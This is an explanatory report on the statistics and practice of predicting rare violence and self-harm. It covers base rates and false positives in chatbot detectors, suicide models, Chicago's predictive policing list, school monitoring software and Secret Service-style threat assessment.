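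Specificity is easier to test because harmless people are plentiful, but the test has to include a very large number of them. A detector that flags none of 10,000 harmless users could still have a false-positive rate of 3 in 10,000, which would wrongly flag 300,000 people in a billion. To show that the rate is no higher than one in a million, the developers would need to test three million harmless users without a false flag. The same limit applies to the perfect specificity in Vanderplas and Vanderplas's example. Even if their rule had cleared 99,900 harmless people without a mistake, it could still flag up to about 30,000 in a population of a billion.

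These limits depend on the test users resembling the real ones. A new crime series or video game could lead many harmless people to ask about poisons or rifles in ways the test data did not include, and the false-positive rate would be higher than the one measured in the test.

A study with few positive cases can measure a test's specificity much more precisely than its sensitivity. *Accuracy of risk scales for predicting repeat self-harm and suicide* (Steeg, Quinlivan and colleagues, 2018) used data on 3,962 hospital patients, 18 of whom died by suicide within six months. One scale had a sensitivity of 89 per cent, but with so few deaths the true figure could have been anywhere from 65 to 99 per cent. Its specificity was 11 per cent, with a range of only 10 to 12 per cent because that estimate was based on thousands of surviving patients.

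In 2001, Reddy and colleagues had good reason to distrust any formula for predicting school shootings, because nobody had enough cases to build one with many risk factors or to show that it worked.

### The student with a weapon

Reddy and colleagues also worried that an assessor could give the base rate too much weight. They gave the example of a student who has a new weapon and warns friends to stay away from the library on Friday. In their view, an assessor who starts from the tiny base rate of school shootings will end with a low estimate even if every known risk factor is present, and so may dismiss an obvious warning. They acknowledged in a footnote that critics of violence assessments usually complain that assessors give base rates too little weight.

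But a low base rate leads to a low estimate of a person's risk only if the evidence is weak. Suppose a country has 50 million students and 50 of them will attack their school in the coming year, so the base rate is one in a million. Five of the 50 attackers get hold of a weapon and tell friends when and where they will attack. So do 45 harmless students, perhaps because they own a hunting rifle and make a stupid joke. Five of the 50 students who do both are attackers, so a student who does both has a 1 in 10 chance of attacking.

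The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how Bayes' rule applies to this case. Together, the two facts have a likelihood ratio of about 111,000, which raises the estimate from one in a million to one in ten. An administrator who accepts the base rate therefore still has good reason to act before Friday, so the example doesn't justify setting the base rate aside. It also counts against the claim that no equation could work, because a formula could include the same two facts and would pick out the same student.

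However, it would make a poor screening tool, because 45 of the 50 attackers in this example never warn anyone in this way. A school that waited for such a warning would miss those 45. Nine out of ten students who do give one are harmless, and the administrator should take that into account when responding.

### Adding human reviewers

A company can check a flag before acting on it. OpenAI, for example, has people review flagged conversations because automated systems may not fully capture intent or nuance. A second stage like this can greatly reduce the number of harmless users the company acts against.

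In the billion-user example, a detector with a specificity of 99.99 per cent flags 900 attackers and about 100,000 harmless people for review. If the reviewers keep 90 per cent of the attackers and clear 99.9 per cent of the harmless people, 810 attackers and about 100 harmless people remain flagged. The review raises the PPV from 0.9 per cent to 89 per cent.

This works because the likelihood ratios of successive tests multiply, as Matthews explains. The detector's ratio is 9,000 and the reviewers' is 900 (90 ÷ 0.1), so the combined ratio is 8.1 million. Multiplying that by starting odds of about one in a million gives odds of roughly 8 to 1 that a person flagged by both the detector and the reviewers is an attacker.

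The multiplication is valid only if the reviewers' ratio describes the people the detector has already flagged. A reviewer who clears 99.9 per cent of ordinary users might do much worse with this group, because its harmless members are the ones who look most like attackers. A man might write a first-person story about stalking his former boss, with real street names, and never mention that it is fiction. The detector might flag the story as a plan, and a reviewer who reads the same conversation may make the same mistake. If reviewers share the detector's errors and clear only 90 per cent of the harmless people flagged, 10,000 remain alongside the 810 attackers, and the PPV is about 7.5 per cent.

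Reviewers will catch more of the detector's mistakes if they have information it lacked. Sometimes the rest of the conversation is enough, for example if the man asks an hour later which literary agents accept thrillers. If nothing in the account settles the matter, reading it more carefully may add very little, and reviewers would need evidence from elsewhere, such as from people who know the user.

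The second stage also has drawbacks. The reviewers wrongly clear 90 attackers and the detector has already missed 100, so the whole process misses 190 of the 1,000. The reviewers, who are strangers, also read private conversations from about 100,000 harmless people. If each case takes ten minutes, the work would occupy nine or ten full-time reviewers for a year. If the first stage had a specificity of 99 per cent, the work would occupy more than 900.

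Reviewers may also become careless. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024) warn in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* of "alarm fatigue" among clinicians who receive many false alarms. If 111 of every 112 cases turn out to be harmless, and reviewers rarely learn what happened afterwards, they could easily start clearing cases out of habit.

### When is a flag worth acting on?

Meehl and Rosen proposed calling a test efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. None of the four detectors in the billion-user table meets this standard. A company that flags nobody makes 1,000 errors, one for each attacker. The best detector in the table makes 1,100, because it misses 100 attackers and wrongly flags 1,000 harmless people.

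But this way of counting treats every error as equally bad. Almost everyone would say that failing to stop a massacre is worse than interrupting a harmless person's chat. A better rule must account for what the company does with a flag and how much good or harm results.

Suppose that a flagged person has a probability p of being an attacker. Acting on a true case brings an expected benefit B, and acting on a false one has a cost C. A true case comes up with probability p and a false one with probability 1 − p, so acting is worthwhile on average when

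p × B > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C ÷ (B + C)

The rule comes from medicine, where it gives the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) traces it to Pauker and Kassirer, who wrote the same formula with one letter changed, as 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), where H is the harm of treating someone who does not have the disease. Djulbegovic and colleagues add that doctors have not widely adopted the rule because its thresholds have seemed implausibly far from the ones they apply in practice.

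B is how much acting improves the outcome in a true case, and C is how much it worsens the outcome in a false one. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the loss is 95 if a disease is left untreated and 15 if it is treated, so B is 80. Treating a healthy person causes a loss of 5 and leaving them alone causes none, so C is 5. Doctors should then treat anyone whose chance of disease is above 5 ÷ (80 + 5), or about 6 per cent.

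For attacks, B depends on how bad an attack would be and how likely the response is to prevent it, so a response that never prevents an attack has no benefit, however dangerous the person is.

As a mild response, the company might pause the chat and show a crisis line number. If this stops one attacker in 1,000, B is a thousandth of the harm of an attack. If interrupting a harmless user is a millionth as bad as an attack, the PPV must be at least about 0.1 per cent. The detector with a specificity of 99.99 per cent has a PPV of 0.9 per cent, well above this threshold. Using it for a year, the company would prevent about one attack and interrupt 100,000 harmless people. The detector with a specificity of 99.9 per cent would fall just short of the threshold.

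Health researchers have reached similar results with real costs. In *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021) responded to a review that had questioned whether suicide prediction models, most of which had a PPV below 1 per cent for death by suicide, were useful in practice. They modelled two ways of helping flagged patients, and counted a programme as worthwhile if it cost no more than $150,000 for each additional year of life in good health. Safety planning with follow-up phone calls, at about $96 a patient, needed a PPV of only 0.8 per cent for suicide attempts or 0.07 per cent for deaths. Cognitive behavioural therapy, which is more effective but costs about $1,088 a patient, needed 1.7 per cent for attempts or 0.2 per cent for deaths. Several existing models were accurate enough to meet these thresholds.

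Seyedsalehi and Fazel conclude that a low PPV may not be a problem if the flag does no harm and the response has other benefits. This reasonably describes a phone call to a depressed patient, who may welcome it even if they were never going to attempt suicide. It fits a flag for violence less well, because stopping an attack mostly benefits the potential victims, while a false flag harms the person flagged.

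**A police visit.** A visit is much more likely to stop an attack, but it is also much worse for a harmless person. It can frighten a family, lead to a search or an arrest, and occasionally end in violence. Suppose a visit stops one attacker in four. The threshold is then about 3.8 per cent if a wrongful visit is a hundredth as bad as an attack, and 0.4 per cent if it is a thousandth as bad. Even the detector's unreviewed flags would meet the lower threshold.

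The second result would mean sending police to the homes of 100,000 harmless people, which many readers will find absurd. One reason is that the formula compares a visit only with doing nothing. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer's original paper, uses two thresholds to allow for a third option. The doctor does nothing below the lower threshold, orders another test between the two, and treats above the higher one. A company can also send a case to reviewers before it calls the police. The next table compares the options.

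| Policy | Attacks prevented | Harmless people visited | Wrongful visits per attack prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police visit everyone the detector flags | 225 | 100,000 | 444 |
| Review first, with reviewers who share the detector's errors | about 203 | 10,000 | 49 |
| Review first, with reviewers who clear 99.9% of false cases | about 203 | 100 | 0.5 |

Even the weaker kind of review spares 90,000 harmless people a visit, but it also allows about 22 attacks that the police would otherwise have prevented. That is about 4,000 wrongful visits avoided for each additional attack. Ignoring the modest cost of the reviewers' time, the review is worth doing unless an attack is more than about 4,000 times as bad as a wrongful visit. Someone who puts the ratio at 1,000 should therefore still want the review.

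The student Reddy and colleagues describe has a 1 in 10 chance of being an attacker, which is high enough to justify a police visit under either of these valuations. A quick conversation with him and his parents might do as much good at a much lower cost.

The hardest part of the rule to estimate is p. The PPV is an average over everyone flagged, and some of those people will be much more dangerous than others. Seyedsalehi and Fazel argue that prediction tools should give each person a probability instead of sorting people into high and low risk, so that clinicians can set different thresholds for different responses. They stress that these probabilities need to be well calibrated. Of all the users a model gives a 5 per cent chance of attacking, about 5 per cent should go on to attack. The rule of three offers a rough check. If the company followed 60 such users and none of them attacked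 anyone, a true rate of 5 per cent would be barely plausible. The check no longer works once the company or the police have intervened.

C may also rise with the number of people flagged. One mistaken police visit affects a single household, but if users read about thousands of such visits, people with violent thoughts may stop mentioning those thoughts to the chatbot, including some who wanted help. The detector would then have less evidence to work with.

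## How have detectors of rare violence and self-harm performed in use?

The calculations so far used hypothetical detectors. Hospitals, police forces, schools and social media companies have run real ones for years, and where published figures exist, most flags have usually been wrong. The rarity of violence and self-harm explains some of these failures but not all. Police in Chicago, for example, received a list of people at high risk of being killed and used it to look for suspects.

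### Violence by known offenders

Prisons, courts and psychiatric hospitals use scoring tools and checklists to judge whether someone in their care will be violent. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) combined results for 73 groups of offenders and psychiatric patients, nearly 25,000 people. The tools for predicting violence had a median PPV of 41 per cent, compared with 0.9 per cent for the invented detector with a specificity of 99.99 per cent.

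Yet these tools are much less discriminating than that detector. They flagged 92 per cent of the people who became violent but also 64 per cent of those who did not, so their likelihood ratio was only about 1.4. The PPV was high because violence was common. In the typical group, 32 per cent of people became violent during the follow-up, so an assessor who flagged everybody would have been right about a third of the time. At these rates, a tool would flag about 730 of 1,000 people.

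The tools were more useful for identifying people who were unlikely to become violent. Of those rated as low risk, 91 per cent did not become violent. Fazel and colleagues concluded that the tools could inform treatment but should not be the only basis for detaining anyone. Even with a PPV of 41 per cent, a court would have to detain about two people to prevent one from being violent.

A later review, *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023), looked only at patients leaving secure psychiatric hospitals. About 12 per cent of these patients receive a new conviction for violence within two years. The review found 50 studies, nine of which reported error rates for violent reoffending, with PPVs from 30 to 74 per cent. The reviewers judged 49 of the 50 studies to be at high risk of bias, which weakens this evidence. Only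 one study had checked whether the predicted probabilities matched what happened.

### Suicide among patients

Death by suicide is much less common than reoffending, even among psychiatric patients. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the models that American health systems were developing and simulated their use. Its main result, as summarised by SMI Adviser, an information service on serious mental illness, was that most models had a positive predictive value (PPV) below 1 per cent. Ross and colleagues were responding to this result.

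Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) concluded that machine learning models using health records were no better than the older risk scales at predicting suicide and self-harm, though many researchers had expected them to be. Their review, *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, combined 53 studies covering 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or self-harm. In studies that followed groups of patients, the models flagged 45 per cent of the patients who died by suicide and cleared 95 per cent of the other patients. The PPV was 6 per cent for suicide and 17 per cent for self-harm that needed hospital treatment.

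Their likelihood ratio of about 10 was still far higher than that of the tools for offenders, but the table shows that even a ratio this high helps little when the outcome is rare. The last three rows come from Spittal and colleagues, who calculated the PPV of a model with a likelihood ratio of 10 in different populations.

| Outcome and population | Base rate | Likelihood ratio | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
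| Violence by offenders and psychiatric patients | 32% | 1.4 | 41% |
| Further self-harm within a year of hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 10 | 66% |
| Suicide within a year of hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 10 | 17% |
| Suicide within a year in the general population | 0.01% | 10 | 0.1% |

The base rate also depends on the period the prediction covers. About 6.5 per cent of patients harm themselves within a year of leaving a psychiatric hospital, but only 2.1 per cent do so in the first four weeks, when a warning would be most useful. Spittal and colleagues calculate that a model with a likelihood ratio of 20 would have a PPV of 58 per cent for the year and 30 per cent for the four weeks.

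Some published results look much better because of how the researchers chose their patients. One study of 600 children in emergency departments reported a PPV of 90 per cent, but nearly half of them had harmed themselves. If only 1.5 per cent had, the yearly rate in the general population, a model with the same likelihood ratio would have a PPV of about 14 per cent. A chatbot company that tested a detector on equal numbers of attackers and harmless users would get a similarly inflated PPV.

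One model in the review is an exception, predicting suicide among more than three million psychiatric outpatients with a likelihood ratio of over 850 and a PPV of 14 per cent. Two other outpatient studies of similar size, also covering 90 days, had likelihood ratios of 11 and 13. Because the difference is so large, the model needs to be tested independently before anyone relies on it.

The ordinary models find real cases. In one of those two studies, the highest-scoring 5 per cent of patients accounted for 48 per cent of the suicides in the next 90 days. Only about three in every 1,000 flags were correct, but a health service that could offer help to only one patient in 20 would reach far more of those at risk by using the model than by choosing patients at random.

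Spittal and colleagues nevertheless consider the models too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. Ross and colleagues had found that follow-up phone calls could be worth their cost even when the PPV was below 1 per cent. The disagreement is partly about the alternative to prediction. Spittal and colleagues would assess the needs of everyone who comes to hospital after self-harm and offer them all effective aftercare, so the hospital would not need to rank them. A chatbot company can likewise show a crisis line, its cheapest response, to every user who mentions suicide without predicting which of them will die.

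### Terrorists in large databases

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials hoped that computers could find terrorists by searching records of purchases, travel and communications. A National Research Council committee of scientists and other experts concluded in *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) that automated identification of terrorists was "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal" of technology development.

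The committee compared the task with detecting credit card fraud, which computers already did well. Banks have many confirmed frauds to learn from, their records are fairly complete and consistent, and they can clear up a false alarm by contacting the customer. Investigators have very few confirmed terrorists to learn from, and the information about them is scattered through free text, video and audio. A search for unusual patterns would mostly find unusual but innocent behaviour, and the false leads would use up the investigators' time.

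The committee did think it useful to search data for a known pattern, such as the preparations for an earlier plot. It said analysts could use the results to decide where to look next, but officials should never arrest or search anyone because of a data-mining result alone. It also distinguished evidence of capability, such as buying suspicious materials, from evidence of intent, such as what a person reads or searches for online. Inferring intent is more subjective and intrudes more on privacy, and the committee warned that suspecting people because of what they read was a step towards punishing thought.

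One of the committee's technical objections has become much weaker since 2008, because language models can now process enormous quantities of free text. But confirmed terrorists are still scarce, and chat logs consist largely of what people ask and think about, the kind of evidence the committee worried about most.

### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

In March 2013 the Chicago Police Department sent its district commanders the names of 426 people at high risk of gun violence. A computer model had identified people who had been arrested with someone who later became a homicide victim, or with someone who had been arrested with such a victim. Staff then adjusted the list using police intelligence.

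Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, followed the 426 people on the list for a year (*Predictions put into practice*, 2016). Three of them were among the city's 405 homicide victims. People on the list were killed at more than 200 times the rate of residents with no criminal record, so the model had identified a real difference in risk. Even so, 423 of the people on the list were not killed, and the list missed 402 of the victims.

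A longer list would have included more victims, but also many more people who were not killed. Another 17,754 people had at least one of the same links to an earlier victim, and 64 of them died by homicide that year. If the department had listed them too, the list would have covered about one in six victims, but only one in 270 people on it would have been killed.

Twenty-nine of the 426 people, or 6.8 per cent, were either shot or arrested for a shooting. Nine were arrested for a shooting, and the records confirm for only four of them that it took place after the list appeared.

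These low numbers are mainly a result of rarity, but the police also used the list badly. The first version of the model predicted who would be killed, but according to the department, officers consulted it after a shooting to look for possible suspects. That may be why people on the list were nearly three times as likely to be arrested for a shooting as similar people who were not on it. Commanders received almost no guidance on what to do with the names. Saunders and colleagues watched commanders give 48 presentations on crime in their areas, and the list did not come up in more than two-thirds of them. Most districts just told officers to contact the people on the list. The pilot had no detectable effect on homicides or on the chance that someone on the list would be shot.

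Later versions scored far more people. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that 399,412 people had a score by July 2018. The model covered anyone arrested in the four years before the calculation, so a driver arrested for speeding could have a score while a gunshot victim with no arrests had none. It treated an arrest as evidence of a crime even if a court had acquitted the person. Nobody updated the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. These problems would have made the scores unreliable even if shootings had been common.

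Police also misunderstood what a score meant. About 16 per cent of the people with scores were confirmed gang members, but one commander put the share of members and associates at about 95 per cent, and an intelligence officer thought that everyone with a score belonged to a gang. All sworn officers could see the scores, which also reached prosecutors and the sheriff's office. Someone whose score led to a warning visit from the police could face harsher charges if later arrested.

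The model may have improved. Its developers reported in 2015 that 29 per cent of the 400 people at the top of a later ranking, or about 116, were involved in gun violence within 18 months. If that is right, it would be a strong result for such a rare outcome. But involvement included being a victim, and neither the department nor RAND evaluated versions two to five. The department ended the programme in November 2019.

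Baltimore has since had better results by identifying people differently and, more importantly, by planning what to do once they were identified. Since January 2022, police have led weekly meetings that identify people at high risk of shooting someone or being shot. A detective, an outreach worker and a community member typically visit each person to explain the risk. Outreach organisations offer help with housing or work, while detectives and prosecutors build cases against people they suspect of shootings. Only one of Chicago's 22 districts tried anything similar during the pilot.

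*Reducing Gun Violence at Scale* (Kapustin, Chalfin and colleagues, 2026) compares the district where the programme began with similar parts of Baltimore, and estimates that shootings and homicides there fell by about a third within 18 months, without an increase in total arrests. Three of the eight authors are paid for work supporting the city's strategy, but the two lead authors are not. The study does not report how many of the people named would have shot someone, so it cannot show that the meetings were better at prediction than Chicago's model. The district was also an unusually favourable place to look for future shooters, because the number of people shot or killed there each year had equalled 0.5 per cent of its population.

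### School monitoring software

The program Gaggle scans students' school accounts, including emails and documents, for signs of danger such as violence or self-harm. Over ten months it sent more than 1,200 alerts to the school district in Lawrence, Kansas. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, according to an Associated Press analysis carried by Fortune (2025). More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework.

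That leaves more than 400 alerts that officials did not dismiss. This is a far better rate than most suicide models achieve, but an alert counts as correct in Lawrence if the school found something that deserved attention, which is much more common than a suicide or an attack. The count also leaves out students in trouble whom the software missed. Gaggle's error rates are hard to compare between districts because companies keep such figures private, and the public sees them only if schools do their own counting.

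The homework alerts resulted from missing context, which the teacher who set the assignment could have supplied. According to the AI Incident Database, Gaggle says trained staff check flagged material for false positives before schools receive it. If so, the Lawrence alerts that proved to be non-issues had already passed human review, probably by people who knew neither the student nor the assignment.

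In Vancouver, Washington, the alerts covered nearly 2,200 students in a year, about 10 per cent of enrolment, and about one in four students at the district's arts school. These figures come from an investigation by the Associated Press and the Seattle Times, reproduced in Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. One student at the arts school had to go to the principal's office because of a short story with a mildly violent scene. If one student in a million attacked their school each year, a district of this size would expect one attacker about every 45 years, so the alerts can have almost no value as predictions of school shootings.

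Detectors may be useful even when the student they flag is not dangerous. A counsellor in the district said that an alert gave her a reason to meet a student she might not know and "build that relationship". However, Fortune reports that police in other places arrested children over jokes.

Students in Lawrence sued their district in federal court. They object to the search of every student's writing without suspicion of wrongdoing, the Lawrence Journal-World reported, so a more accurate program would not resolve their objection. The district replaced Gaggle with a rival product, ManagedMethods, in autumn 2025 and asked the judge to dismiss the case. In April 2026 the judge ruled that the change did not make the lawsuit moot, according to a Signegy blog post, *Kansas School Swapped AI Surveillance Tools to Escape a Lawsuit* (2026).

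### Automated reports of child abuse

A detector can overwhelm investigators even when the crime is not rare, as reports of child sexual abuse material show. American law requires online platforms to report such material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes the reports to the police. Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, sent more than 27 million reports in 2022, according to The Decoder's *Using AI to detect and report child abuse material on social media*.

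As with threatening messages, the evidence already exists when the classifier runs, and investigators mostly complain about the reports they receive afterwards. MLex reported the testimony of a witness from the national centre, who said that the same viral images and memes arrived "over and over again". Other reports concerned hacked accounts but identified only the original owner, which sent the police after the wrong person. She said that the quality of reports declined severely in 2024 and that at one time about two-thirds of the country's specialist police units refused Meta's tips, but that the centre had seen some improvement recently.

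Other investigators describe a continuing problem with Meta's tips. An agent in New Mexico testified that his department received twice as many in 2025 as in 2024, and that many lacked the images or text he needed or did not describe a crime. Newser's *US Child Abuse Investigators* adds that a 2024 law widened what platforms must report, and that officers suspected Meta of reporting too much to avoid penalties.

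Skipping human review can cause further delay. If nobody at the company has looked at the material, American investigators need a warrant to open the report. Getting one can take days or weeks, and automated reports often lack the details a warrant requires.

None of these accounts gives the share of tips that led to an arrest or a child's rescue, so nobody can calculate a PPV from them. Some tips clearly contain usable evidence, so a police unit that refuses a company's tips because too many are useless will miss some that could have led it to a child.

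## How does threat assessment judge whether someone poses a threat?

Threat assessment starts with a person who has already come to notice, and it sets out what the investigator should find out and do next. Chicago's police commanders, by contrast, received a list of names with almost no guidance on what to do with it. The Secret Service procedure that Fein and Vossekuil describe goes from identification to assessment, case management and finally closing the case.

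### From the first report to a closed case

Some people identify themselves, for example by threatening a governor or insisting that they have a special relationship with a film star. Others are reported by a worried relative or colleague who knows whom to call. The National Threat Assessment Center's *Behavioral Threat Assessment Units* (2024), the Secret Service's guide for state and local police, recommends a low threshold for looking into such reports. In one example, a family calls the police about a relative who has lost his job, blames his former boss for his divorce and says he has nothing left to lose. The police should look into this even though he has committed no crime.

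If someone is in immediate danger, the police deal with that before they assess anyone. Otherwise they usually begin with a preliminary inquiry, which may mean talking to the person who made the report, the person who was reported and someone who knows that person well. The investigator then either closes the case or moves to a full assessment, which involves more interviews, reviews of employment, school and medical records, and sometimes a search of the person's home.

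Fein and Vossekuil advise investigators to start by presuming that someone who has only shown an odd interest in a public figure poses no threat, and to look for evidence against this. If the person has also looked for a weapon, the investigator should presume that they do pose a threat and look for evidence that they are harmless, such as an innocent reason for wanting the weapon. This makes sense even though attacks are rare, because few harmless people both have an odd interest in a public figure and look for a weapon.

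When a person seems to pose a threat, the investigator informs the target's protectors and tries to turn the person away from violence. The investigator usually tells the person about the investigation and which behaviour has to stop. The investigator may also ask the person to report travel plans and check in regularly, and may enlist relatives, clinicians or probation officers. For a mentally ill person, staying in treatment may be enough. If the person belongs to a militant group, the police may prefer to keep the investigation secret.

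To close the case, the investigator must be able to explain why the person once seemed dangerous, what has changed in their thinking and behaviour, and why they are unlikely to be a threat in future. Fein and Vossekuil suggest ending contact gradually, because some people come to see the investigator as a source of help. The agency should keep the file for at least several years in case the person comes to its attention again.

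### Making a threat and posing one

People make threats for many reasons, including anger, a wish for attention and a hope that somebody will stop them. Fein and Vossekuil describe a prisoner serving several life sentences for murder who writes to the governor threatening to kill him. The prisoner is clearly dangerous, but he may only want a transfer or more status among other inmates, and he has little chance of reaching the governor. They contrast him with someone who may well pose a threat despite having threatened nobody. This person attends three of a politician's events within a few weeks, the last time with a pistol, and cannot explain why.

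Posing a threat takes capacity as well as intent, so the danger can change when either does. For example, a man who gives up his guns is less of a threat even if he is just as angry.

How much weight a direct threat deserves also depends on who receives it. According to *The Concept of Leakage in Threat Assessment* (Meloy and O'Toole, 2011), direct threats predict violence better when the person making the threat has a closer relationship with the target. A threat to a former wife is therefore more worrying than the same words sent to a senator. The paper also cites research on 34 adolescent mass murderers, many of whom had threatened their targets beforehand. None of the 43 people who attacked public figures had done so, so a rule based on attacks on public figures could mislead a school.

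### The investigator's questions

Fein and Vossekuil treat an attack as the product of four elements: the potential attacker, an event, a situation and a target. For the man who lost his job, the investigator would ask how he has coped with severe stress and whether another event like the dismissal or the divorce is likely soon. The situation includes the people around him, who may tell him that violence is unacceptable or encourage it. The investigator also needs to know how easily the man could reach his former boss and whether the boss is taking precautions.

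Borum and colleagues set out ten more detailed questions:

- What was the motive for the statement or action that attracted attention?
- What has the person told anyone, or written down, about their intentions?
- Have they shown an interest in earlier attacks, attackers, weapons or extremist groups?
- Have they harassed or followed anyone, or done anything else that could lead to an attack?
- Do they have delusions or hear voices giving orders, and have they acted on these before?
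- Are they organised enough to plan an attack and carry it out?
- Have they recently lost a relationship, a job or their standing, and are they in despair?
- Does their account match what they have done?
- Are people who know them afraid of what they might do?
- What in their life could make an attack more likely, or less?

To judge whether someone is organised enough to carry out an attack, Borum and colleagues recommend working out what steps the attack would require and whether this person could take them. Mental illness does not settle the question. The final question covers protective factors, such as supportive relatives or a good relationship with a therapist, as well as foreseeable dangers. If an employee's last appeal against dismissal is due in three weeks, the investigator knows when to pay closer attention.

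Investigators use the answers to judge whether the person is moving towards an attack and, if so, how quickly. They do not add the answers up to a score.

### The letter of September 1988

One of Fein and Vossekuil's examples shows how these questions differ from those based on a profile. In September 1988 a presidential candidate held a rally in a small southern city. Three days later, somebody sent an anonymous letter telling the candidate to leave the race. The writer claimed to have stood within shooting range at the rally with a gun, and promised to shoot next time. The envelope also contained three photographs of the rally. Analysts thought the photographer had been within 100 feet of the candidate.

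| Questions based on a profile | Questions an investigator would ask |
|---|---|
| Is the writer a man between 20 and 40? | Who took the photographs, and from where? |
| Is the writer unemployed? | Does the writer have a gun, and did anyone see one at the rally? |
| Does the writer live alone? | Has the writer been to other rallies or looked up the candidate's schedule? |
| Has the writer been mentally ill? | Why send a warning instead of shooting? |

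Nobody can answer the questions on the left about an anonymous writer, and even if the police had a suspect, the answers would fit many other people. But the photographs give investigators a lead. They show that somebody stood close to the candidate, though not that this person had a gun or wrote the letter. Police could compare them with other pictures of the crowd to find out where the photographer stood and who was nearby.

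According to Fein and Vossekuil, people rarely act on anonymous threats, but a threat from someone who may have been near the target deserves special concern. A few of the people they studied had sent anonymous threats because they were unsure about attacking and hoped to be stopped. Meloy and O'Toole doubt that hoping to be stopped is a common motive, though they are discussing people who reveal their plans to third parties. The 1988 writer may have wanted to be stopped or to frighten the candidate into withdrawing. Either way, the candidate's bodyguards needed to know about the letter before the next rally.

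Fein and Vossekuil do not report how the case ended. If the police had found the writer, they would ideally have interviewed the writer at home, where they might see weapons or notes. If the writer had a friend's photographs but no gun or travel plans, there would be a threat, and perhaps a crime, but little sign of an attack. A recently bought gun and a hotel booking in the next city on the candidate's tour would suggest that the writer was preparing an attack.

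### Checking the story with other people

Fein and Vossekuil advise investigators to look for facts that can be checked, because suspects and informants may lie. In one of their examples, a prisoner may have written a threatening letter and signed another prisoner's name to get him into trouble. If a man says he was in another city on the day of a rally, the investigator should ask for the hotel receipt. Asking his wife whether he is "the type of person" who would attack the mayor is rarely useful.

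Official records can also mislead. The National Threat Assessment Center gives the example of a man who has stalked women for years but whose police record shows only one trespassing charge. Different people see different parts of someone's behaviour. A parent may notice a new rifle while a classmate hears a remark about shooting people, and neither may seem alarming alone.

The case of Matti Saari, a Finnish student, shows how much an interview can miss. In September 2008 police questioned him about videos in which he fired a gun at a shooting range. He had a licence for the gun and had broken no law, so they let him keep it. The next day he killed ten people at his college. Meloy and O'Toole report that two years earlier he had shown a friend a video about school shootings and said he wanted to do something similar. He had also told his half-sister that maybe he should start shooting at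 his school, but she thought he was joking. Interviewing the friend and the half-sister would have given the police a much better idea of what the videos meant.

Corroboration can also count in a person's favour. Friends may confirm that a frightening message was a quote from a film, or an employer may confirm that a supposed stalker was in the area for work.

### Warning behaviours and the pathway to violence

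Meloy, Hoffmann and colleagues (2012) grouped the signs that assessors look for into eight warning behaviours. *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism* traces the idea to studies of people who tried to approach the British royal family or sent them strange messages. Most of the eight describe a recent change or act, which makes them more useful for judging immediate danger than fixed facts such as age. The definitions below are shortened from Deisinger's *Summary of Proximal & Distal Warning Behaviors* (2021). The examples of pathway behaviour, identification, leakage and direct threats are of real attackers described by Meloy and O'Toole, and the other four are invented.

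| Warning behaviour | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Researching, planning, preparing or carrying out an attack | The Columbine killers get a friend to buy them a semi-automatic pistol |
| Fixation | Growing, unhealthy preoccupation with a person or cause | A man talks about little except his former boss, and his friends stop calling |
| Identification | Seeing oneself as a warrior or as similar to earlier attackers | A man who later shoots students posts photographs of himself brandishing weapons |
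| Novel aggression | A first act of violence, separate from the planned attack, perhaps as a test | A woman who has never hit anyone attacks a stranger |
| Energy burst | More frequent or more varied activity related to the target | A stalker who drove past an actor's house once a month starts going every day |
| Leakage | Telling a third party about an intention to attack | A man tells people to watch television tomorrow because he is going to shoot police officers |
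| Last resort | Growing desperation, with violence seen as the only option left | A man who has lost his final appeal says the court has left him no choice |
| Direct threat | Threatening the target or telling the police beforehand | A teenager tells his target, "Tomorrow you find out if you live or die" |

Leakage can be hard to recognise at the time. In 1966 Charles Whitman told a university psychiatrist that he had fantasised about shooting people from the campus tower. The psychiatrist did nothing, and five months later Whitman shot people from the tower. The psychiatrist later explained that other students often said similar things. Some attackers leak nothing. Andrew Kehoe, who blew up a school in Bath, Michigan, in 1927, apparently told nobody, although neighbours had heard blasts on his farm and he had bought explosives in small amounts from different shops.

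Practitioners often place such behaviour on a pathway to violence. The training presentation *Warning Behaviors* (2016) lists its stages as grievance, ideation, research and planning, preparation, breach and attack. Ideation means coming to think of violence as an answer to the grievance, and breach means getting past the target's protection.

*The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* (Amman, Kupper and Meloy, 2026) describes a case that fits these stages closely. Robert Bowers, who killed 11 people at a Pittsburgh synagogue in October 2018, had come to believe that Jews were organising immigration to replace white Americans. In April 2018 he began planning an attack. He considered killing particular Jewish leaders before choosing a synagogue near his home that seemed poorly protected. He studied its website to learn the layout and the busiest times, practised at a shooting range and finally got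 in by shooting out a window.

People do not always move steadily along this path. In January 2009 George Sodini took loaded guns to carry out a mass shooting but lost his nerve. Seven months later he killed three women at a fitness centre near Pittsburgh. An assessor who met him in February might have taken the abandoned attempt as a sign that the danger had passed.

Some research on warning behaviours includes the comparison group that the original attacker studies lacked. *Some warning behaviors for targeted violence* (Meloy, 2012) describes a small German study comparing school shooters with students who had made threats but had no intention of attacking. The shooters were much more likely to show five of the behaviours, including fixation and novel aggression but not leakage.

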